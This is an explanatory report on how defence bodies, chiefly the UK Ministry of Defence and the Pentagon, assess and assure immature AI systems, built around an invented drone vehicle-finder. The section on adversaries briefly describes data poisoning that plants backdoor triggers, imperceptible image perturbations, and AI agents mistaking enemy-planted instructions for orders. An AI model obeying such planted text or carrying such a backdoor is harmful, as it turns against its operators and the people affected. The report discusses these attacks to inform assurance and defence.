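# Building trust in immature AI systems for defence and critical infrastructure

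## What makes an AI system immature, and what trust in it means

Armed forces, security agencies and operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) before there is an agreed way to prove that it works. An AI system is immature if nobody has yet shown, with adequate evidence, how it behaves in its intended setting, however capable it looks in a demonstration. Governments and suppliers disagree about what to do with such systems. Some would withhold them until that evidence exists, while others would use them early and learn from the results. A middle course is to extend trust in stages. Some suppliers also set their own limits on what buyers may do with the systems.

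In an invented example, a small company builds a tool that finds vehicles in drone video. The company trained it on several thousand aerial photographs in which people had drawn a box around every vehicle, and the tool now draws the boxes itself. At a demonstration over a dry training ground in July, it boxes nearly every truck in view, faster than the analysts sitting beside it. The army considering the tool would use it in another country, in winter, with a different drone, against people who hide their trucks. The army has to decide how much it can conclude from the July demonstration about how the tool would perform in those conditions.

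*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes one real tool of this kind, Maven. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) set up Maven in 2017 as a flagship AI project. It picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, so the figure counts purposes, not copies in service or people relying on them. It also doesn't show how many of the 378 have good evidence behind them.

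### The readiness scale

Engineers rate how developed a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, with seven levels. The usual version now has nine. The table paraphrases the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* and applies each level to the vehicle finder.

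| TRL | Stage reached | The vehicle finder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers publish work on how software can learn to recognise shapes |
| 2 | Application formulated | Someone proposes finding vehicles from the air |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A rough model finds cars in a handful of photographs |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | Model and video software run together on a desktop computer |
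| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The same set-up copes with recorded drone video, blur and haze included |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | The July demonstration |
| 7 | Prototype works in an operational environment | The prototype flies on the army's own drone in a winter exercise |
| 8 | Finished system passes its qualifying tests | The final version passes the army's trials |
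| 9 | System proven in real missions | Analysts have used it on operations, with success |

The step from technology readiness level 6 to level 7 is large. In the US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Levels in the DoD*, a simulated operational environment is enough for level 6, while level 7 requires a prototype in a real one, such as a test-bed aircraft. GAO advises moving a technology into product development at level 6 at the earliest, and preferably at level 7. It also warns that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk.

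The scale fits learned software rather badly. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, software at level 7 has lost most of its bugs and software at level 8 is thoroughly debugged. But a vehicle finder that misses a truck under a tree has no faulty line of code to correct. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) notes in a short guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, that it can be hard to know what to change when an AI algorithm fails its tests. A level also holds only for the environment in which the system reached it. Engineers know to requalify an aircraft part for a hotter climate, but snowfall may be just as big a change for the vehicle finder, even though the product stays the same. This report discusses readiness scales made specially for AI alongside the case for extending trust in stages.

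### Why a capable system can still be immature

Nobody wrote down in full what the vehicle finder is supposed to do. With ordinary software, engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones until each matches a piece of code, and a tester can trace any piece back to the need it serves. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that governs AI projects in the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), says that in machine learning, where a system learns its task from examples, this tracing often fails at the most detailed level. The examples have to stand in for the missing detail, and Dstl observes that they express the requirements only in part. The people who drew the boxes had to decide, one picture at a time, whether a burnt-out tank or a trailer without its cab counted as a vehicle. They may have decided inconsistently, and the tool learned from whatever they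 did. The developer also has to choose how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. An army would care far more about an ambulance marked as an armoured car than about a missed motorbike, but the tool will reflect that only if somebody built it in.

Looking inside the tool does not settle much. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that even the developers of the most advanced AI models cannot interpret their internal mechanisms. They have to judge a model by how it responds to inputs they select, and no selection covers everything. A system can therefore give the right answer for the wrong reason. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI may pick up on different features of the data than a person would. If most of the training photographs showed trucks on dry ground, each trailing a plume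 of dust, the tool may have learned to detect dust instead of trucks. It would still have performed well in July, when the ground was dry.

Test results can also become outdated through drift. Drift is a change in a system's performance because the world, the data or the system has changed since testing. For example, the opposing force may swap its army trucks for civilian pickups, or the drone may get a new camera. The supplier may also retrain the tool on snow scenes and make it worse at sand, an effect engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The ministry therefore requires its teams to test old behaviours as well as new ones after every update, and to monitor both the system and its surroundings in use. Dstl adds a less obvious cause of drift, that the computer on board a vehicle or drone may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the model. Agentic AI, which pursues a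 goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and information, can drift without an update. Richard and colleagues argue that if it keeps a memory between sessions, what it has retained can alter its behaviour while the version number stays the same.

Opponents may also try to deceive the system, and Dstl lists deliberately misleading inputs among the conditions that a system should expect in operation. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong answer. Someone who tampers with a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour only in particular circumstances. Camouflage netting and plywood decoys might work just as well. A success rate measured in a test may therefore not hold against an opponent. If the tool misses one truck in twenty, that figure applies to trucks that nobody parked to avoid detection.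 An opponent who works out how to park trucks so that the tool misses them will park them all that way, which would raise the miss rate.

### What has eased since 2018

*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) included a section on "AI immaturity" that listed what UK defence needed and AI could not yet provide. Commanders needed AI they could trust with decisions they would deeply regret getting wrong. It had to withstand an enemy trying to deceive it, perhaps with AI, and to link forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It also had to cope with new settings that offered very little data, and to work across coalitions whose members trust one another to different degrees. Finally, it had to run on small computers near the fighting and communicate over crowded and contested radio links. The paper described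 each of these needs as an open research question. It advised the MOD to start with uses where the algorithms were mature and the data existed, and to be wary of overselling the rest.

Linking scattered forces and sources has moved furthest, from a research question in 2018 to a procurement. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues cite it as a sign that militaries are now buying such systems for command and control. The launch does not prove that the system works, and the Pentagon has promised testing throughout development and fielding, when the system goes to the people who will use it in operations.

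Deception has, if anything, become harder to deal with, because an AI agent that reads documents may mistake an instruction planted by an enemy for an order. The models remain opaque, so the worry about high-regret decisions stands. Coalitions also remain difficult. Richard and colleagues describe a case in which a nation connects its own system, with its own rules of engagement and secrecy, to a shared one, and the configuration that testers certified is immediately out of date. There is less evidence on scarce data, though the MOD still listed it in 2024 among the problems that AI projects should plan for. Small computers were still a concern in 2021, when Dstl warned that the hardware in the field often cannot match the hardware used for training. The clearest progress since 2018 is in what AI can do, but it does not seem to have become much easier to show that a system will perform as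 well when facing an enemy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that a person holds. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for MOD project teams, uses a common definition from organisational research, in which trust is a psychological state where someone intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, meaning that the system deserves trust whether or not anyone gives it.

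Trust in a system can easily fail to match its reliability. An analyst who stops checking the vehicle finder after July trusts it, and may be wrong to. One who rechecks every frame by eye does not trust it, and if the tool is reliable, the army has paid for it and saved no time. An army wants calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. With calibrated trust, the analyst relies on the boxes over open fields but searches the woods by eye. The UK Ministry of Defence makes this an aim of training, and wants trainees to see unusual cases in which the system performs poorly as well as ordinary ones.

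In a 2018 article on autonomous weapons, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based on a system's predictability from trust based on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions, as between people. They argue that predictability might be enough for a simple tool, but that an operator working with a weapon that adapts to its surroundings needs the interpersonal kind, which the training and buying practices of the time did little to foster. Software may not have values or beliefs to understand, but the distinction still matters in practice. The vehicle finder's analyst mainly needs to know where it fails, whereas someone supervising a system that picks its own search area also needs some idea of its objective.

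A slick demonstration can produce trust in an AI system, but showing that the system is trustworthy takes evidence that other people can examine. *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on adopting AI, treats assurance as the way to show trustworthiness. The audience for that assurance includes colleagues, industry and society at large, who have to decide whether to trust the ministry as well as the AI system.

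### Assurance, testing and the operational design domain

Assurance means gathering evidence about a system and arguing from it how much confidence the system deserves. Dstl notes that it guarantees nothing. It also has to include attempts to make the system misbehave, and assessors who find no failures have probably not looked hard enough. How much assurance is enough depends on how serious a failure would be, how likely it is, and how widely and for how long people will use the system. A dozen drones used for one week need less assurance than thousands used for ten years. Dstl warns that with too little assurance, an army may use a tool while it is still unsafe or fail to use a good one.

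This work usually produces an assurance case, a structured document that contains claims about the system, evidence, and an argument linking the two. For the vehicle finder, a claim might be that the tool marks at least 95% of the trucks in view when the drone flies by day over open farmland at a height of 300 to 800 metres. The evidence might be forty winter flights on which it marked 1,920 of 2,000 trucks. The argument must include reasons to expect similar results in future operations. Perhaps the army used the same drone and camera that it will use in the field, and an independent team parked and camouflaged trucks that appeared in none of the training photographs. The argument must also account for weaknesses in the evidence. For instance, 2,000 sightings of the same thirty trucks are much weaker evidence than sightings of 2,000 different ones.

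*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses the Pentagon's need for both speed and rigour, likewise organises everything around explicit claims, with evidence ranging from records of where the training data came from to cybersecurity test reports. Claims and evidence are easier to inspect than the argument connecting them, which Richard and colleagues regard as the weak link for agentic systems. A supplier can have a clear claim and a thick file of results while nobody has examined whether the results support the claim.

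Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, defines this as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. Testing generates data, which evaluation then judges against stated criteria. Testing showed that the tool marked 1,920 of 2,000 trucks. Evaluation must determine whether 96 per cent is good enough when most of the 80 missed trucks stood under trees. Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field the system as separate from both, because whoever makes it must also weigh operational need, cost and schedule. An army with no analysts to spare might sensibly accept a tool that a better-staffed one should refuse. The MOD lists AI among the developments that challenge its established ways of testing, and how well tests predict behaviour in service is a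 separate, large question.

The claim about the vehicle finder applied only in daylight, over open farmland and within a range of heights. The stated conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence requires testing across the whole domain and at its edges, proof that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain, and monitoring during use to check that the system is still within it. For example, the vehicle finder might stop drawing boxes and show a warning at dusk. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, its teams must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker intended it for and those of military use.

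Maturity is always relative to the domain in which a system is used. A pipeline company might buy the same vehicle finder to spot diggers near its line. The company knows the ground and the weather, its patrols still drive the route, and nobody disguises diggers to fool a camera. The tool could be mature there and immature over the winter front, even with the same code.

### Who holds the evidence

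Five parties matter in most disputes over such systems. A research laboratory, such as Dstl or a university department, develops methods and studies how they fail. The supplier turns a method into a product. The buyer writes the requirement and pays; in Britain that is often Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement organisation. The operator, here the analyst's unit, uses the tool and bears the consequences of its mistakes. A safety regulator checks whether the risk to people is acceptable. The roles can overlap, since the MOD buys systems, operates them and has its own regulators.

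The supplier, the army and the operator each lack information that another has. The supplier knows what went into the training photographs but may never learn where the army plans to fly, while the army may have no right to see the photographs. The operator will be the first to notice that the tool is failing in snow, probably after everyone else has approved it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI it develops itself. It acknowledges that this can be harder to achieve than with traditional software, and that its teams may have to build extra assurance capacity where a supplier's evidence falls short. The supplier may also lack evidence, because most developers build on other firms' software and data. In that case, the ministry expects the supplier to argue convincingly that these components have not undermined confidence in the whole system.

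## The case for proof before use

The army can wait another winter to use the vehicle finder and still change its mind in the spring, but if it starts too early, it cannot undo a strike on an ambulance that the tool flagged and an analyst passed on. In peacetime this is a convincing reason to wait. A pipeline company loses little by testing its digger-spotting tool for another six months, whereas a ruptured line may kill people. In a war, waiting can also kill people, so the case for proof needs more than an appeal to caution. Soldiers may be ambushed, for example, by trucks that a tired analyst overlooked while the tool was still being tested.

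A better argument is that a trial can reveal mistakes that would go unnoticed in use. An analyst can see when the tool has marked a haystack by mistake, but if it misses a truck, the field just looks empty. In a trial, the army can count the misses because its own people parked the trucks. On operations, nobody has a list of where the trucks are, so an army that hopes to learn from use may spend months learning mainly about false alarms.

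Risk also grows with use, so Dstl ties the amount of assurance to exposure. Suppose the vehicle finder makes an average of one dangerous error in every 10,000 hours of flying. Twelve drones that fly ten hours a day for a week log 840 hours, and the army has about an 8% chance of seeing at least one such error. Two thousand drones that fly 500 hours a year for ten years log ten million hours, and the army should expect about a thousand errors. The errors may also come in clusters, because every copy of the tool has the same weaknesses. One analyst may mistake a trailer for a truck where a colleague would not, but all copies of the tool may start to fail in the week the ground freezes.

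The army can use the same arithmetic to work out how much testing it would need. If a system runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true hourly failure rate is below roughly three divided by the number of hours run. To show that dangerous errors occur less than once in 10,000 hours, the army would need about 30,000 faultless hours. Forty faultless two-hour winter flights would not rule out an error every 27 hours or so. Testers can learn more from each hour by staging hard cases, such as an ambulance in a column of army trucks. Even so, few buyers could do enough testing to measure the rate of a rare failure before use, so "proof" has to mean evidence in proportion to the stakes. Dstl adds that reducing either the risk or the exposure reduces the danger. An army with little evidence could therefore fly fewer drones for less time.

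The law of war also requires some evidence in advance. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the protocol, and although the United States has not, the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A lawyer can judge a rifle round largely from its physical effects, but judging a munition that selects its own targets requires testing to establish how often, and in what conditions, it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

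The vehicle finder is probably not a weapon while it only draws boxes for an analyst, though lawyers could disagree once the boxes feed directly into strikes. If the army later connected the tool to a munition, it would have to review the combination. The supplier has no such duty. An army that leaves the legal question until delivery may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it cannot lawfully use. The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* takes the position that nobody can delegate accountability for military effects to a machine. A commander can hardly answer for a tool whose behaviour nobody has established. The law therefore supports the demand for evidence, but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't settle how much evidence is enough.

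### What the UK directive asks for

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known in UK defence as JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936), is the fullest public example of rules built on this reasoning. Part 1, the directive, dates from November 2024 and covers AI from the first idea to disposal. The word "must" marks a compulsory step, and "should" marks good practice that teams apply as far as possible. The UK Ministry of Defence gives object-recognition software for surveillance as an example of what the rules cover, so they apply to the vehicle finder. They do not cover public search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools.

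The ministry does not ban any category of AI. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is, and that teams could probably find a responsible way to deliver most concepts. But it tells teams not to adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. For riskier systems, teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology. For instance, the army would have to explain why it wants the vehicle finder rather than more analysts.

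Every project has to apply five ethical principles:

- **Human-centricity.** The team must identify everyone whom the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and show that the benefits justify any harm. For the vehicle finder, that includes people who drive civilian lorries near the front.
- **Responsibility.** Named people must answer for each thing that contributes to the outcome. One of them would answer for the accuracy of the boxes in the training photographs.
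- **Understanding.** Each group needs to understand the system well enough for its own role. The ministry concedes that it may be impossible to explain a single decision by a learned system, and relies on testing to establish how the system performs overall.
- **Bias and harm mitigation.** The team must look for unwanted bias in the data and the model. If most of the pickups in the training photographs belonged to militias, the tool may treat a farmer's pickup as military.
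- **Reliability.** The system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Robust here means that it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design.

The ministry expects these principles to conflict and leaves teams to balance them case by case. For example, explaining the tool in enough detail to satisfy a civilian regulator might also help an enemy hide trucks from it.

### Who has to approve the risk

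A team must assess the ethical risks at the start of a project and again whenever a change in scope or output alters the overall risk. The team estimates how severe and how likely each harm would be, then gives each use case one of five ratings. The rating determines who has to approve the use case. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rating | Who approves | A use of the vehicle finder that might earn it |
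| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | The Army or another large defence organisation, which may delegate the decision | Counting vehicles in the army's own depots |
| Moderate | The same | Warning guards at a base of approaching vehicles, as a supplement to patrols |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments | Pointing analysts to vehicles over the winter front |
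| Severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally ministers | Supplying likely targets to commanders |
| Critical | The same | Guiding a munition |

The same software can therefore need approval from a local manager or from a minister, depending on its use. This fits the risk-exposure argument, because a cheap tool can do great harm. The ministry says that a project may have to go to senior committees even if its cost alone would not require this.

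However, teams calculate the rating from residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. The vehicle finder's main safeguard is the analyst who checks the boxes. If the team assumes that the analyst will catch nearly every error, the rating may drop from severe to moderate, which keeps the decision inside the Army. With an immature system, nobody may have shown that analysts do catch the errors, so the team would be relying on an untested assumption to decide how senior a person should examine the system. The ministry reduces this problem somewhat by giving special attention to AI in physical attacks and in novel or contentious uses.

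*The UK's AI Principles*, a training card made with Dstl's help, lists some of the questions an assessor asks. They cover how the system might fail, who would suffer, how someone might misuse it, and what would probably happen if nobody used it. The last question means that the assessor considers the harm from delay as well as the harm from error. For example, a team that asked it might find that analysts without the tool miss a quarter of the trucks.

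If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the project must stop safely until people can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### Testing the vehicle finder, and testing it again

Before testing, the team has to define the tool's operational design domain, which here is daylight over open farmland from 300 to 800 metres up. The ministry also wants limits on where the system operates, when it operates or what it does. For example, the army might block the tool over towns, switch it off at sunset and prevent it from labelling anything as hostile. Such limits leave testers fewer situations to cover, which makes the remaining risk easier to measure.

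The team must then set performance targets and show that the tool meets them, with confidence that matches the harm a failure would do. Where AI replaces people or older technology, their performance can serve as a benchmark. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. However, a tool that finds 96% of the trucks could still be riskier than unaided analysts who find 90%, because analysts may miss trucks more or less at random, while an opponent can exploit the tool's blind spot under trees.

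The directive keeps three sets of data apart. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to decide when they have trained it enough, and a separate team uses verification data to check the result independently. Where possible, that team should collect its own data. If it only set aside every tenth photograph from the supplier's collection, all taken in dry, sunny weather, the tool could pass even if it didn't work in snow. The data should also come from sensors like those on the real system, and rare things may need to appear in it more often than they do in the world. A random sample of battlefield traffic might include two ambulances, far too few for training or testing.

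For the vehicle finder, the independent team would fly tests inside the domain, at its edges and beyond them. The tool has to meet its target both inside the domain, at 500 metres over a field at noon, and at the edge, at 800 metres in the last half-hour of daylight, where a tool that did well in July might fail. Beyond the domain, at 1,200 metres after dark, it does not need to find trucks but must still behave safely. The ministry asks teams to consider whether a system should shut down when it fails or carry on in a reduced form. An analyst could manage without the boxes, but if the drone also relied on the tool to avoid parked vehicles when landing, a sudden shutdown might be more dangerous.

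Monitoring continues after the tool passes these tests and enters use, and an expert should make additional checks where its output supports an important or risky decision. The army must demonstrate satisfactory performance again after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, even if the model itself is unchanged. If it moves the tool to a second type of drone, it must analyse the differences between the two and deal with any that matter. The directive leaves the frequency of monitoring to the context. That is reasonable, since conditions at a depot and on a front line change at different speeds, but it also means that one team could check hourly and another yearly under the same rule.

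MOD teams must also require the small company that made the tool to show that it has the people, processes and experience for a product of this kind. The origin of all the training and test data must be on record, partly so that nobody can slip in a hidden weakness. The contract should cover support throughout the tool's life, including access to the data and algorithms and ownership of the intellectual property. Without that access, the army might be unable to retrain the tool for snow if the company went bankrupt.

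CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, finds that the requirements for monitoring and renewed assurance do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. The MOD's standard conditions on intellectual property date from a time of patents and technical drawings, and do not cover training data or the numerical weights that make up a trained model. A project team can therefore have a duty under the directive but no contractual right to the material needed to fulfil it.

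### Research projects and exceptions

The directive applies to research at every technology readiness level. At level 3, when the vehicle finder was a rough model and a handful of photographs, its researchers would have had to analyse the ethical risks and plan how to manage them. If they asked volunteers to label pictures as part of a study, they would also have had to follow the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) rules on research with human participants. They would not have needed forty winter flights, because the MOD asks for effort proportionate to the maturity and nature of the AI.

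A practical reason to start so early is that a researcher can record the source of each photograph in a few seconds, while an assessor who asks five years later may get no answer. Starting early also carries the risk that a laboratory will spend its time on forms for ideas it soon abandons. The ministry recognises this risk and warns its own organisations not to handicap essential research by accident.

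The directive lets projects tailor its requirements if they cannot meet them all, but the team must assess and manage the extra risk. Suppose the company bought a tenth of its photographs from a firm that no longer exists, and cannot show who took or labelled them. The army could retrain the tool without those photographs, or it could keep them, test the tool specifically for hidden triggers and restrict it to low-risk uses. The directive is similarly flexible about older AI already in use, which teams should bring into line as far as possible.

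Tailoring makes the directive workable but could also leave it with little force. Part 1 does not list any requirements that teams must always meet, apart from the general rule against adopting AI that is too risky to assure. Much therefore depends on whether the person who accepts the extra risk is independent enough to refuse. Refusing will be hardest when purchases are urgent in wartime. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a discussion of how the process for urgent requirements might have to change for AI.

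### The officers responsible, and the handbook

Each large defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that all the AI projects in their charge have suitable assurance. Every year the organisation's board sends the second permanent under-secretary a statement, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. When a system changes hands, the officer handing it over must make sure that someone in the receiving organisation is accountable for it, and the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. If Defence Equipment & Support bought the vehicle finder and passed it to the Army, the Army's officer could not later claim to have been unaware of its trouble with trees.

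*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the officers' first annual statements, describes their role as strategic. Technical assurance remains with the project teams and their experts, and the officers do not test or certify anything themselves. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer by then, from the three armed services to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The report describes responsible AI in the ministry as at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported not yet using AI.

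In their statements, all the officers said the biggest challenge was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. This matters a great deal because the system relies on judgement. The directive calls for adequate evidence, sufficiently frequent monitoring and explanations that suit the audience, and an inexperienced team may not recognise any of these. The officers also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that it still has to turn general policy into usable guidance for particular kinds of AI. However, it reports that the directive gave some project teams more confidence to proceed.

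This is the ministry's account of its own progress, based on officers' reports on their own organisations. It gives no figures for how many systems they assessed, sent back or withdrew. It therefore doesn't show whether the directive has kept any poor system out of service, which is the main thing a rule of proof before use should do.

Some of the missing guidance appeared in 2026, when the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's central body for AI expertise, published the AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes it as a step-by-step guide that follows the life of a system, with templates, checklists and a map of who should raise a problem with whom. The handbook sorts the people involved into business, technical and user groups and stresses that all three should contribute, so an analyst who knows what a winter road looks like would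 help the engineers test the vehicle finder. It presents assurance as a cycle, in which the team would fill in a model card, a short record of the tool's purpose, performance, limits and risks, and revise it when the first snow brings new results. A separate system card covers the drone, the software and the setting around the model.

Whittaker notes that the legal and ethical part of the handbook was still in development when he wrote. Part 2 of the directive is also hard for outsiders to examine. According to *Supporting Resources*, another of the training cards made with Dstl, the public cannot obtain its toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and suppliers have to ask their contacts in the MOD or Dstl for it. So outsiders can see that a severe rating goes to the top of the ministry, but not exactly how a team arrives at it.

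### Whether the directive still stands

The MOD issued the directive internally in the first half of 2024 and released version 1.1 of Part 1 that November. It promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. No revised version seems to have followed, and CSIS treats the 2024 text as still in force.

The policy around the directive is changing, however. In June 2026 the defence secretary and the ministry's most senior officers and officials signed an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), urging everyone in defence to be bold and adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. They promised a new strategic approach to AI, work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework, and an attempt to develop ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier. This does not repeal the directive, but a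 project team choosing between a missed deadline and a thin assurance case now has a letter from the ministry's leaders that stresses speed.

### Can anyone meet the standard?

Even without that pressure, no team could follow the directive in full. In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls it an "ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. A critic might say this undermines the whole position, because if the methods for producing proof do not exist, a demand for proof either keeps useful systems out of service or becomes a formality.

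*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's structured review of the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936, identifies eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance, but that implementing it will take better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they analysed the requirements and did not follow projects, they can show where a team is likely to struggle but not how often teams fail.

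The first of these difficulties arises with the vehicle finder. It found 96% of the trucks in forty winter flights, but the directive sets no pass mark to compare that with. The ministry deliberately provides no scale of dependability and leaves whoever owns the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. UK defence is not unusual in this. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, reviewed 37 British and EU documents on assurance and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

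CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum evidence it would accept at each of the five risk levels. Suppliers would then know what to aim for, and a risk owner under pressure would find it harder to accept too little evidence. The minimums would probably have to specify kinds of evidence, such as an independent trial in the intended climate, because one error rate could not suit both a tool that finds vehicles and one that sorts job applications. A fixed rate would also tempt suppliers to build systems just to pass the test.

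Managing the evidence is a large part of the job for a learned system. The army has to know which version of the model flew on which drone, with which camera and after which round of training. Otherwise, the results of the forty flights may apply to a version that no longer exists. An analyst may also come to depend on the boxes, so the directive asks teams to identify other sources of information that the operator could use. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), the ministry's ethics advisers would go further and put more emphasis on ways for a person to disagree with the machine. The vehicle finder, for example, might have a button that removes a box and sends the frame to the developers.

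The ministry replies to this in the same cover note, which says that an organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. For example, if the army has no footage of snow by November, it could limit the tool to snow-free farmland, have analysts check every frame, record the first winter flights over its own training areas, and let an independent team decide in February whether to widen the domain. The ministry's answer seems good when people know how to collect the missing evidence.

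A route to compliance is a weaker answer when nobody has a method for producing the proof. Planning cannot show how the tool would perform against an opponent who has studied it, because testers have no agreed way to predict this from a staged trial. The cover note also sets no deadline for completing a route to compliance and no penalty for failing to complete one. A project could remain on its route for years while the army used the tool daily without proof, under a directive that calls for proof first. To prevent that, whoever approves the plan could set a date on which permission to use the tool lapses unless the evidence has arrived.

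## The case for fielding early and learning in use

While the vehicle finder is in trials over the winter, analysts keep searching the drone video by eye, and they miss trucks too. People who favour early fielding see those misses as a harm of the delay. They would give the tool to the analysts now, seat the supplier's engineers beside them, and correct the tool as its mistakes come up.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made this argument to Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). Before Project Maven began in 2017, he writes, the Pentagon kept soldiers at a distance from technology development, and too often got tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers guessed correctly that software could sift drone video for analysts, who often watched it for sixteen hours a day. But this wasn't enough, because the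 analysts also had to manage PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. Once the Maven team recognised this, it placed engineers alongside the users to study how they worked and build tools to suit. A laboratory accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, but an exercise with real analysts might have, so Stanley's account is better evidence for early contact with users than for early use in combat.

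The case for fielding early also rests on competition. Stanley cites estimates that China has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing behind AI in recent decades. Opponents can also adapt faster than tools are approved. If an opponent changes the camouflage on its trucks every month, a tool that takes two years to approve will always be designed to detect camouflage that is two years out of date.

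Finally, developers can correct software far faster than they can correct an aircraft. If the vehicle finder mistakes haystacks for vehicles on Monday, the supplier might have a better version ready by Friday. Suppose the army flies 100 drones for 40 hours each per week, or 4,000 hours in all. A mistake that happens once in 50 hours will turn up about 80 times in the first week, but a dangerous error that happens once in 10,000 hours will probably not turn up that week at all. A week without errors rules out only error rates above roughly one in 1,300 hours, and if a new version arrives every Friday, no version flies long enough to rule out lower rates. Learning in use therefore works well for frequent mistakes that people notice, but badly for rare ones.

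### What the Pentagon ordered in January 2026

The Department of War (2026) adopted this view as policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued on 9 January. Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wants staff to rebuild each process the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, not just add AI to it.

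Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show how. They include a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, a simulation project, and GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel. Each project has a single leader and short deadlines.

| What has to happen | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Each service, command and agency names at least three projects to follow the first seven | 30 days |
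| The services and other components hand over catalogues of their data | 30 days |
| An office that refuses a request for data justifies the refusal to a senior official | 7 days |
| Users take part in a first demonstration of each pace-setting project | 6 months |
| The newest commercial models reach the forces | 30 days after public release |

The 30-day rule for new models is also a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth's reason is that models improve so quickly that the forces should not be using months-old versions.

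He then lists "blockers" to remove, including limits on data sharing, slow contracting and hiring, and authorisations to operate, which are the permissions software needs before it can run on military networks. The list also includes test and evaluation. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Congress has written some testing into law, but the Pentagon's detailed rules on software and testing are mostly its own instructions, so the board could waive many of them. The Pentagon had already cut the staff of its independent test office in 2025.

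The memorandum justifies all this with the judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues what people intend, though in a document about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. The memorandum applies the judgement both to tools that draft emails, where it may well be right, and to tools that recommend targets, where it is much harder to accept.

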